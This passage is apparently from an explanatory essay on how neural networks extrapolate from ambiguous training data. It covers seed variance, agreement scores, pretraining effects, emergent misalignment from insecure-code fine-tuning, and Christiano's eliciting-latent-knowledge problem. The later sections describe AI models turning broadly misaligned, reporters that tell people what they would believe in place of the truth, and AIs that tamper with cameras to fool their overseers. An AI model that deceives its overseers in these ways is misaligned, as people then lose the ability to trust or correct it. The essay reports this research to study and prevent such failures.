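The median scores for the recurrent networks don't show how much the runs differed. For the SRN with attention by content, the share of main auxiliaries ranged from 17% to 90%, depending only on the seed. Someone who trained only one such network could have reported a strong preference for either rule.

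McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider range among 100 copies of BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. They trained each copy on MNLI, a standard dataset, to judge whether one sentence implies another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the runs differed only in the starting weights of a small output layer and in the random grouping of examples during training.

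On ordinary MNLI test questions, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The test that separated them, from a collection called HANS, used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The two sentences have the same words, but neither implies the other. A model that predicts implication whenever the words match gets every such pair wrong, while one that tracks who visited whom gets them right. The copies scored between 0.0% and 66.2% on these pairs, so even the best was far from reliable. Their ordinary test scores showed almost none of this variation.

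The original researchers suggest that training can end in many places that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in the 2023 paper, fits this suggestion. They found that copies that relied on matching words and copies that used grammar lay in separate "basins" of the error landscape, which are regions of low error with higher error between them. More training of the same kind may therefore not move a copy from one basin to the other, although nobody ruled out such a move for these 100 models.

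The seed made much less difference for the joined digits and photographs. Shah and colleagues also combined the predictions of several independently trained networks on their data, a common way to improve accuracy, but the combination still did not use the complex features. If every network has the same strong bias, averaging their predictions can't remove it.

Suppose a learner ends up with P in 98% of runs and with Q in the rest. On an input where P and Q disagree, two runs give the same answer about 96% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²). If it learns each rule in half its runs, two runs agree only half the time. So if changing the seed often changes the answer, that is a sign that the learner's bias between the two rules is weak. If it rarely does, the bias is strong, but it may not favour the intended procedure. If five trained networks all agree, the behaviour is stable, but all five may be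 reading the digit.

### Changing the outcome by choosing the inputs

Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022), in *Task Discovery*, turned agreement between runs into a measurement. Take a set of images and label them in any way at all. Train two networks on these labels with different seeds, then count how often they give the same answer on new images. For a labelling τ, the *agreement score* is

AS(τ) = Pr[f(x; w₁) = f(x; w₂)]

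where x is a new image, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two trained networks. No one needs to know the correct labels of the new images. With two possible labels, a score near 0.5 means that the networks agree about as often as two coins.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers first divided the ten kinds of object into two groups of five. These human labels scored around 0.85, whereas random labels scored close to 0.5. The researchers then used an automatic search to find other labellings with high scores. Some followed colour, with blue sky or water on one side and orange images on the other. Many had no meaning that a person could easily see. As an illustration, the researchers labelled images by whether one pixel was greener than a threshold. These labels would look random to most people, but they scored about 0.98, and a trained network labelled new images correctly 96% of the time.

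They then put the images on which a human labelling and one of these other labellings agreed into the training set, and the images on which the two disagreed into the test set. They did not change the images or their human labels. For data with more than two classes, the other labelling matched only a grouping of the classes, so it only partly determined the human label. The table compares test accuracy on the human labels after a random split and after this kind of split.

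| Images and task | Random split | Chosen split |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten kinds of object | 78% | 41% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces), blond or not | 94% | 42% |
| ImageNet (varied photographs), many classes | 59% | 29% |

Both kinds of split had about the same size and class balance, so the drop came from which images the networks saw. Most people choose training images for convenience rather than to mislead a network, but a set chosen for convenience can also lack the images to which two rules would give different labels.

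For CelebA and ImageNet, the competing labels came from an untrained network with random weights. The CelebA task has only two answers, so when the trained network is wrong about someone's hair on the test set, it gives the same answer as the random network. This happened on 58% of the test faces. The result fits the view that functions which often come up in random draws of the weights have an advantage in training, here even over an ordinary category like blond hair.

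The agreement score also helps to predict which of two labellings a network will follow. The researchers paired up ten discovered labellings and four human ones, and trained networks on the images where each pair agreed. On the test images, the networks usually followed the labelling with the higher score if the difference was clear, and followed neither if the scores were similar. The scores come from training on each labelling separately, so they can be used to predict the result for a pair before anyone trains on the ambiguous set. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) therefore treats the score as a measure of how well a labelling matches a network's inductive bias.

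Nobody has a theory of why this works, and the forecast requires both labellings in advance. It also applies only to the type of network that produced the scores. Convolutional networks are a standard design for images. On human labellings, the scores of one such network correlated at 0.8 with those of a plainer, non-convolutional network, but the correlation fell to 0.17 when the researchers included labellings discovered with the convolutional network. Testing only human labellings would have made the two types of network seem much more alike than they are.

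The inputs also mattered for sentences. Transformers did better on German questions than on English ones, even though both training sets were ambiguous. Ahuja and colleagues suspect that the more varied verb forms in the German sentences gave more hints about their structure. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) likewise attributes unstable learning of structural rules to the data.

Adding examples that contradict one of the rules had a stronger effect. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 sentences that fitted only the structural rule to the original 100,000, the models moved the correct auxiliary every time after a few thousand training steps. The researchers could no longer find a set of attention heads that followed the first-auxiliary rule, even after trying 128 combinations of search settings. The added sentences and their labels removed the ambiguity from the training set, but the original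 labels stayed the same.

### A list of words or an abstract pattern

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that the number of different symbols in the data decided which rule a network learned. They trained transformers from scratch to continue a pattern. Each input had three symbols that showed the pattern and two that began a new example. The symbols were arbitrary, but English words can illustrate the task. After "cup hat cup, pen jar", the answer is "pen", because the third word repeats the first (ABA). After "cup hat hat, pen jar", the answer is "jar", because the third word repeats the second (ABB).

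In the fully ambiguous version, half the vocabulary appeared only in A positions and the other half only in B positions. A model could use the abstract rule, checking whether the third word matches the first or the second. It could also memorise which half each word belongs to, then give the first word of the new example if the third word is an A word and the second word otherwise. Both rules are right on every training input.

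To separate the two rules, Li and Webb swapped the two halves, so that former A words appeared only in B positions and former B words only in A positions. The memorised list then always gives the wrong answer, while the abstract rule still gives the right one. All the models did nearly perfectly on ordinary test inputs, but they failed the swapped test when the vocabulary had 100 words and passed it when the vocabulary was much larger.

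Description length offers a simple explanation. Recording which half a word belongs to takes about one bit, so the list needs about 100 bits for 100 words and 10,000 bits for 10,000 words. The abstract rule, like the adding circuit in modular addition, stays the same length. A larger vocabulary can therefore favour the abstract rule even when every label fits the list.

But passing the exchanged test doesn't quite prove that a model ignores the list. The model could instead choose whichever word of the new example belongs to the same half as the third word. This rule also fits all the training data and gives the right answers after the exchange. Inputs whose words all come from one half would distinguish it from the abstract rule.

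Li and Webb also tested whether the models represent the pattern separately from the words. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between ABA and ABB inputs at the third word, and added it to a model's activity as it processed inputs with one pattern. If the model represents the pattern separately, its answer should change to the one the other pattern requires. The *flip rate* is how often this happens. When any word in the data could fill either position, the flip rate was 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, raising the number of patterns from two to ten increased it from 5% to 95%. In a separate experiment, tying every word to one position reduced it from 98% to nearly zero.

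These figures are from when each model first reached 95% accuracy. With further training, models with small vocabularies eventually developed a high flip rate too, much like the late switch in grokking. Li and Webb used no weight decay, so a penalty on large weights can't explain the switch here.

The researchers conclude that the diversity of the data matters more than the architecture. With a large vocabulary, removing any one of three special features of the transformer made little difference to the flip rate, and a plain network without attention showed the same dependence on vocabulary size. These results are compatible with the argument from identical labels, since several kinds of learner can have similar biases on the same task. The models were small and the data artificial, and the researchers say it is unclear how such changes happen in large models trained on mixed data.

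### How often the simpler rule wins

These experiments can't show how often learners choose the simpler rule in general, because the researchers chose the pairs of rules, often to expose a weakness. The result also depends on what counts as simple. In the artificial data of Shah and colleagues, models always learned the rule with fewer cut-offs, even when it was less accurate. Most people would call "move the first auxiliary" simpler than a rule that requires grammar. Most of the recurrent designs learned that simpler rule, but transformers trained to predict every word usually learned the grammatical one.

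One could define the simpler rule as the one that a network learns more consistently, as measured by the agreement score. When both rules fit the labels and their scores differ clearly, the network usually follows the simpler one. But this definition relies on watching the same kind of network learn each rule, so it explains little about why one rule is easier to learn.

The more informative measures count everything a network needs for its training task, such as a whole word list or a grammar. The researchers could make these counts because they built the data themselves, but nobody can yet do the same for recognising a truck.

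A network's size can also change the order in which it learns the rules. With a 50-word vocabulary, Li and Webb's usual 86-million-weight model had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A model with about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task. Li and Webb think the smaller model lacked the capacity for the solution based on word statistics, so it had to learn the abstract pattern from the start.

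## How pretraining changes what a language model extrapolates

Nearly all the networks in those experiments started from random weights. The language models people use are first *pretrained* to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text. Engineers then *fine-tune* the network for a task by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Several rules can fit the labels in that small set, just as with an untrained network. But the learner L in h = A(x, y, L, r) now includes the pretrained weights as well as the fine-tuning method, so the pretraining text also shapes the prior.

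### A word or a verb form

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how the prior changes with the amount of pretraining text. They pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They tested these and the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

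The researchers fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", as in "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase." Sentences in the second class had neither feature. A model could therefore learn either a rule about grammar or a rule about one word. They built 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical rules with five surface rules, such as whether the sentence is in title case. For the test sentences, the two rules led to opposite classifications.

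Only the public model chose the grammatical rule with any regularity, and even it often chose the surface rule. It usually followed grammar when the competing surface cue was the word "the", but much less often when the cue was title case. The other models mostly followed the surface rules.

Most of those models had learned the grammar they needed. When the labels fitted only the grammatical rule, nearly all of them learned it, although two of the four grammatical features were too hard for models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words. The models needed far less text to learn to represent the grammar than to prefer it.

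The researchers also replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The table shows roughly how many of these sentences were needed before a model began to favour that rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Contradicting sentences per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | few or none |

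These are small models by today's standards, and the sentences came from templates.

### Description length with a network to hand

Pretraining can change which rule is shorter. The *conditional description length* of a rule f, written K(f | θ), is the length of the shortest program that computes f when the program can also read the weights θ of a pretrained network. It is Hutter's extra tape of background knowledge, with the network on the tape. For an ideal learner that starts from this network, the odds between two rules that fit the labels are

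Pr(P | S) / Pr(Q | S) = 2^(K(Q | θ) − K(P | θ))

Suppose a program written from scratch needs 5,000 bits to detect snow and 500,000 to recognise labradors. Under a prior that favours short programs, the snow rule then has an overwhelming advantage. But if a pretrained network already computes both features, along with about a thousand others, a program needs only about ten bits to select either one by its number. The snow rule loses its advantage, although neither feature has become simpler in itself.

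The two pointers can differ in length. A sensible code gives the shortest numbers to the most common features, as Morse code gives "e" a single dot. RoBERTa models pretrained on 10 million words already represented verb forms but still preferred to generalise from the word "the". In these terms, more pretraining shortened the pointer to verb form, a feature the models already represented.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, use a similar quantity to measure how much information it takes to adapt a language model. For a task T and a target score δ, they define

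C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given θ

Nobody can compute this exactly, so they searched for short programs of three kinds: a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples, and a small addition to the weights. On school mathematics problems, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The largest, Olmo3-32B, scored 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes). A program that short can't contain much arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the weights already.

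*Post-training*, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, shortened the programs further. After pretraining, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits brought little more improvement. This may be partly because the post-training data included training problems from the same collection.

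This measure doesn't rank two rules that score equally well on a task, because it depends only on the shortest program that reaches that score, whichever rule the program follows. Training, including fine-tuning, doesn't search for the shortest program either, and a rule with a short description may still require a large change to the weights, depending on the method. For instance, the LoRA rank determined whether a student model learned a preference for wolves from lists of numbers.

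### Insecure code and praise for dictators

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about other subjects. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

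Every input in the 6,000 training examples is a request for code, so the examples are consistent with both "write insecure code, and otherwise behave as before" and "behave badly in general". Most people would have expected the model to learn the first.

When Betley and colleagues changed the requests to ask for the same kind of code for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This is consistent with the argument from identical labels, because the requests are the training inputs.

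Turner and colleagues also produced broadly misaligned models by training on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. AI models often write such data, so subliminal learning could explain the result. To avoid this possibility, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, collected answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. Models trained on the most downvoted answers became broadly misaligned. Those trained on the most upvoted answers did too, but less so, which suggests that fine-tuning also undoes some of a model's earlier safety training whatever the data contain.

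*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and finds that two models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in entirely different ways. So "behave badly in general" covers several different rules, all of which fit the training examples.

### Why the narrow rule costs more

A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce this narrow solution. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared it with the general solution, in which the model becomes misaligned more broadly. As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) summarise in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the general solution was more efficient, meaning that it required a smaller change to the weights, and more stable. A penalty for departing from the original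 model's behaviour could suppress the general misalignment, but the misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

The narrow rule resembles "odd, or at least 8". It contains everything in the general rule, "give harmful advice", and adds a condition, "if the question is about medicine". A toy calculation shows why the condition can be expensive. Suppose the network represents a medical question as c + m, where c is a part that all questions share and m is a part that only medical questions have. The two parts are at right angles, and their lengths are 3 and 1. Fine-tuning adds a matrix W, which has to satisfy

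W(c + m) = v

where v is the shift in the network's internal activity that makes an answer harmful. The narrow solution must also leave other questions alone, so Wc = 0. The smallest matrix that does both is vmᵀ, with size |v|. Without the second requirement, the smallest matrix is

W = v(c + m)ᵀ / 10

and its size is |v|/√10, about a third as large. For a question on any other subject, this matrix produces a shift of 0.9v, so a model trained only on medicine gives almost equally harmful answers about everything else.

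Gradient descent that starts from W = 0 reaches this smaller matrix even without weight decay, because each step on a medical question changes W only in the direction of c + m. The digit that belongs to w₈ was 0 throughout training, but every training input contains the shared part c, so whatever the model learns about medicine carries over to other inputs that contain c.

A real network has many layers and represents different medical questions differently, but some measurements agree with the toy version. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity that training and test questions produced before fine-tuning. The more the two overlapped at the last token, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. They also looked for narrow solutions that ordinary training might reach by luck, by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found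 no run that fitted the advice equally well and was clearly less misaligned elsewhere.

Smaller weight changes probably explain the preference better than flatter minima do. In singular learning theory, training can favour a solution because the error hardly rises around it. Nadaf tested for this along directions linked to misalignment in another Qwen model and found that the error rose with the square of the distance, as it ordinarily does. Similarly, *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) finds that in grokking, the size of the weights distinguishes general solutions from memorised ones, and flatness does not. A method that seeks flat regions can still speed up the change from memorised to general solutions once weight decay has made the weights small. Neither experiment compared narrow and general misalignment directly.

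### One author for all the answers

The toy calculation assumes that a single shift v makes answers harmful in every field. Such a shift could come from pretraining. A person's style, honesty and aims affect everything they write, so a network can predict text better if it keeps track of who is writing.

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model (2026) builds on this idea. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes it, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and later fine-tuning data are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

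Suppose the person who wrote the insecure code could be a careful programmer, a saboteur who is otherwise kind, or a thoroughly malicious person. The code makes the careful programmer very unlikely but fits the other two equally well, so the relative odds of those two are still the ones learned in pretraining. Novels and forum posts probably contain more people who are bad in many ways than people whose only fault is writing harmful code, so those odds favour the malicious person. If the request mentions a security course, the writer could also be a teacher, and teachers are usually harmless.

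Nadaf looked for such a character in the network by running the same text through the original model twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once as careful, and recording the difference in internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects lay largely along the same few directions. When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

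These results come from one model with 14 billion weights that had already been through post-training, so they can't establish that pretraining created the shared directions. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which suggests that the narrow and general solutions both depend on these directions.

A less psychological explanation is that training on any text changes many weights, some of which also affect unrelated answers. Nadaf's measurements of the first training step support a mixture of the two explanations. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both versions. A batch of harmless chat pushed it slightly more than the insecure code did. After training, the versions of this model trained on educational code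 were at least as misaligned as those trained on insecure code, unlike in Betley and colleagues' experiments.

The result in *Story Imprinting* is harder to explain without characters. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on third-person stories about humans, which contained no direct evidence about the Assistant. Afterwards, the Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled. For example, if the helpful, friendly characters had an odd habit of talking about crows, the Assistant, which is also helpful and friendly, could pick up the habit.

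### Adding better-behaved AIs to the pretraining text

If fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change the result. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in *midtraining*, the last part of pretraining, which uses more selective data. One model was trained on the ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In one model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations choose the harmful option, and in the other's they choose the acceptable one.

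The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and similar sources, and the artificial documents covered situations from these questions. They based the other 1,503 on textbook chapters and wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
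|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The article column is close to a test on the training material, because there were about 2,800 documents for each question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions is better evidence of generalisation, though they have the same format as the article questions and cover similar risks.

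All four models then had the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples in its first stage. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with aligned AIs in its pretraining text chose the misaligned action on 9% of article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Post-training therefore didn't remove the difference. But the model with additional misaligned AIs in its pretraining text ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, though it had been more misaligned before post-training. Perhaps post-training can suppress a character more easily if the network represents it clearly.

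The extra documents didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment, and they lowered average scores on standard ability tests by two to four percentage points. Pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs with different seeds.

### Does it last in larger models?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a larger test. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of the company's o4-mini. They midtrained one version on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, another on the same number about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training.

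On the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversation, the version with aligned documents and the version with misaligned documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. On tasks in which the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning affected results on the conversation and agent tests more than the choice of documents did.

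The aligned documents made some difference in situations similar to those they describe and almost none in very different ones. This is weaker evidence against the method in general, because the team used only about 340 million tokens from one collection of documents, which they suggest may be too little. They also added the documents only at midtraining, and didn't check whether the models behaved better because they recognised a test.

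The stage of training at which data is introduced could matter a great deal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10% of their pretraining documents, in which the future assistant judges the preceding text by a written list of values. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on the same comments only at midtraining. Both models trained on the same set of tokens overall and then had identical post-training.

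On moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, the model with early comments chose the risky option less often than a model without comments, but the model with late comments did not. The gap between early and late comments grew from about 4 percentage points, for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points, for one with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. So two learners can extrapolate differently after seeing the same material in a different order. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a model into harmful answers.

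Tice and colleagues, in contrast, found little benefit from starting early. After post-training, their models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when the documents appeared throughout training and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. Their documents describe AIs from outside, whereas the comments give the assistant's own judgements. The tests also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Pretraining on the comments can teach a model a character, but Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank if the post-training examples didn't match that character.

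### The same network with two ways of learning

An engineer can also put the examples in the prompt without changing the weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The pretrained network and the examples are the same as in fine-tuning, so any difference in extrapolation must come from the method.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 18 models with up to 13 billion weights. The examples were strings of symbols from an invented grammar, so they could not have been in the models' pretraining data. To pass the test, a model had to give valid strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake.

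Fine-tuning usually worked better on new strings from the same grammar. When the researchers changed the grammar one rule at a time, both methods did about equally well, and did well only on the altered grammar closest to the original. Two methods can score equally while making different mistakes, so the researchers also compared their losses string by string. The losses were positively correlated, but the correlation was always below 0.8 and tended to fall as the number of examples grew. Pretraining seems to have the most influence under either method when there are few examples, and the methods' own biases become more visible as examples are added.

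In-context learning also depended more on the choice of symbols, and did worst with symbols that are rare in pretraining text, even though the grammar was the same. The study covers only one class of grammar and models without post-training. Putting a few of the training examples in a prompt takes little compute and is a useful first check on how a fine-tuned model will extrapolate, but it becomes less reliable as the training set grows.

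### Cheap concepts and cheap characters

An optimist can argue that pretraining makes human concepts easy to teach. People often write about honesty, harm and what others want, so a network that predicts their text will probably represent these concepts, and a few labels may be enough to indicate which one is meant. The results of Warstadt and colleagues support this for grammar. Models with more pretraining were more likely to follow the rule a person would probably have meant, and when they followed the wrong one, they needed fewer contradicting examples to correct them.

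A pessimist can reply that pretraining on the same text also makes it easy for a model to learn to act like a liar, flatterer or villain. Emergent misalignment is an example, since fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code would be unlikely to make a model praise dictators if it had not already learned a general way of being harmful. Pretraining text also includes a lot of writing meant to please an examiner or employer, so a model may learn to say what its labeller would approve of as easily as it learns to say what is true.

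Both can be right, because the odds depend on the difference between the two conditional lengths, not on how short either one is. In the earlier calculation, with a difference of 2,000 bits, the crossover from truthful answering to labeller prediction came after about 25,000 examples. If pretraining cut the difference to 20 bits, the crossover would come after about 250 examples, with two or three mistakes among them. If pretraining shortened truthful answering more than labeller prediction, the crossover would take more than 25,000 examples. The evidence on grammar and on villains doesn't show which of these happens, because neither case involves a choice between what is true and what a labeller believes.

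## Whether a model can inherit the intent behind its labels

People most need truthful answers to the questions they can't check themselves, which are also the questions on which a labeller's opinion can differ from the truth. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) discusses this problem. Suppose an AI manages a woman's investments and also answers her questions about the world. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, she wants it to tell her about the merger. To train it, she collects questions that people can answer reliably and uses their answers as labels.

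### Two policies that give the same answers

Christiano calls answering honestly, to the best of the AI's ability, the *intended policy*. The *instrumental policy* is to give whatever answer scores well in training. When people write the labels, the instrumental policy amounts to labeller prediction. Christiano uses the broader term because changing how answers are scored doesn't remove the problem. If a panel of experts grades the answers, for example, the instrumental policy is to say whatever the panel would grade highly. Both policies give the same answers to questions that people can answer reliably, but they differ on the merger if no person could have worked out that it was coming.

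*Optimism about generalisation* is the expectation that the trained model will follow the intended policy anyway. The hope is that some simple procedure translates the AI's internal picture of the world into ordinary language, and that training will find it. Christiano had discussed alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) with machine-learning researchers for seven years, and his impression was that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected to find a strategy that makes sufficiently capable models generalise this way.

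He gave two reasons for doubt. One is that labels contain predictable mistakes, and the instrumental policy gets a lower training error by reproducing them. In the earlier calculation, this is why predicting the labeller overtook answering truthfully after 25,000 examples. Perfect labels would remove this worry.

His other reason applies even to perfect labels. An AI that has to predict people for its main job, such as a trading model that forecasts what buyers and executives will do, can reuse its prediction machinery to answer questions. To answer honestly, it may need new machinery that puts its own information into words. The instrumental policy may therefore have a short conditional description length, since it needs only a pointer to something the network already contains.

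### When the AI and the labeller divide up the world differently

Christiano also described a case in which labeller prediction could be simpler even if the AI had no other reason to predict people. A person thinks of a garden in terms of trees, cats and fences. An AI might represent it as a huge number of small parts that move together, with no category for trees. Let ω be an observation, such as a video of the garden, and q a question about it. Then

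truthful answer = Answer(q, c(what the AI infers from ω))

labeller's answer = Answer(q, what a person infers from ω)

Both procedures use "Answer", which turns a description of the world in human terms into a reply. The truthful procedure also needs c, a translation from the AI's terms into human ones, which might be a long list of rules about which clumps of parts count as trees. The procedure that gives the labeller's answer instead needs the labeller's model of what tends to happen in the world and how it looks on video. If that model takes fewer bits than c, a learner that is biased towards short procedures will learn to give the labeller's answer.

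Suppose a hacked camera shows a cat in an empty room. The AI's picture of the world includes the hack, so the truthful answer to "Is there a cat?" is no. A labeller who sees only the video answers yes. If the hack leaves a visible glitch, the labeller becomes suspicious and answers differently, even though the room and camera are almost the same as before and the truthful answer is still no.

Christiano hoped to use such sudden jumps to rule out the labeller's answer, but he couldn't find a way to do so. He was also unsure of his argument about length, because the AI's model together with c already implies most of the person's model, so including c might save at least as much length as it adds. He didn't think people really reason this way, and offered the case as a simple example of a difficulty he expected in more realistic cases.

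### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, developed the problem with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of cameras and machinery. The main part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the current video and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the cameras will show next. The AI then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

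Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its calculations, or it couldn't predict that the video would still show a diamond. To get at this information, the engineers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on episodes in which a weak AI runs the building and people can easily see what happens, including any clumsy tampering.

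The report describes two reporters that would fit this training set. The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that represent the diamond's position and translates them into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person who saw them would believe. If a stronger AI later steals the diamond in a way nobody can detect from the video, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

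Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because mistakes only favour the human simulator. With perfect labels, both reporters have the same training error, and the report says it is unclear which one gradient descent would find. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the report, compares the outcome to a coin flip. The argument from identical labels implies that the outcome depends on the learner and the random seed, not on what the labellers intended.

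The report considers making the training episodes more informative by asking a person to run the building, try to fool a colleague who watches the video, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the colleague now gets some labels wrong, because the colleague is sometimes fooled. But a reporter could simulate a colleague who checks every trick the operator could have thought of. This reporter fits the new labels too, and still fails when an AI uses physics that no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the report argues that training a predictor may produce knowledge faster than anyone can explain it to people.

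### Penalties on the human simulator

If the labels fit both reporters, engineers can still add a penalty for some feature of how a reporter works. Christiano and colleagues examined several such penalties in a game where a "builder" proposes a penalty and a "breaker" describes a situation in which training would still choose a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, however unlikely, so a counterexample shows that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work but doesn't show that it would fail in practice.

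A penalty on complexity favours the direct translator over the human simulator only if the translator is shorter. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's terms move further from human ones, whereas the simulator's length depends only on the person. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. The translator might take 100,000 bits if the predictor represents solid objects, but three million if it represents atoms, in which case the penalty favours the simulator.

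Penalising computation time instead could favour the translator, which can use the predictor's existing work to look up what happened, whereas the simulator has to reason from the video to a person's beliefs each time. The breaker replies that this reasoning may be quick in the training episodes. The simulator's computation time would then stay fixed as the predictor grows, while the translator may have to search through more and more variables. The report presents this approach as more promising than penalising complexity, because someone might design episodes that force the simulator to do a lot of extra work. Those episodes would have to be hard for the simulator but not for the translator, and an encrypted message, for example, could defeat both.

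The order of the predictor's calculations could also help separate the translator from the simulator. The predictor computes the video last, so training could penalise reporters that read late results. The translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has worked out that it happens, but the simulator has to wait for the whole video, in case a fake screen tears and reveals the theft. A counterexample is a very competent robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain. Here it would answer "safe" even if the robber goes on to take the diamond.

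A direct translator works with only one predictor, much as a French dictionary works only for French. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with many predictors, and a penalty could be based on how many. A simulator could avoid this penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and outputting nonsense when attached to any other. This adds little to the simulator if the predictor is easy to describe. A predictor based on atoms can be easy to describe, because a few laws of physics cover all the atoms.

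The last penalty in the main text is for inconsistent answers. Suppose two episodes are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. The simulator reports tampering only when it is visible, so people who compare its two answers may notice the inconsistency. A bad reporter could then choose answers that pass every comparison people can make. The effort this takes depends mainly on the people's checks, so it might still be less than translating a very large predictor would take. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight.

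The Alignment Research Center later held a prize competition for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. This should put the human simulator at a disadvantage, because it ignores most of that state. But the simulator could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video, which would make its answers vary without making them any truer.

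The problem may still be solvable. The 2021 report gives Christiano's estimate of perhaps a 50% chance that some training strategy works in every case, and it describes several of the penalties as worth combining.

### Is intent the simpler procedure?

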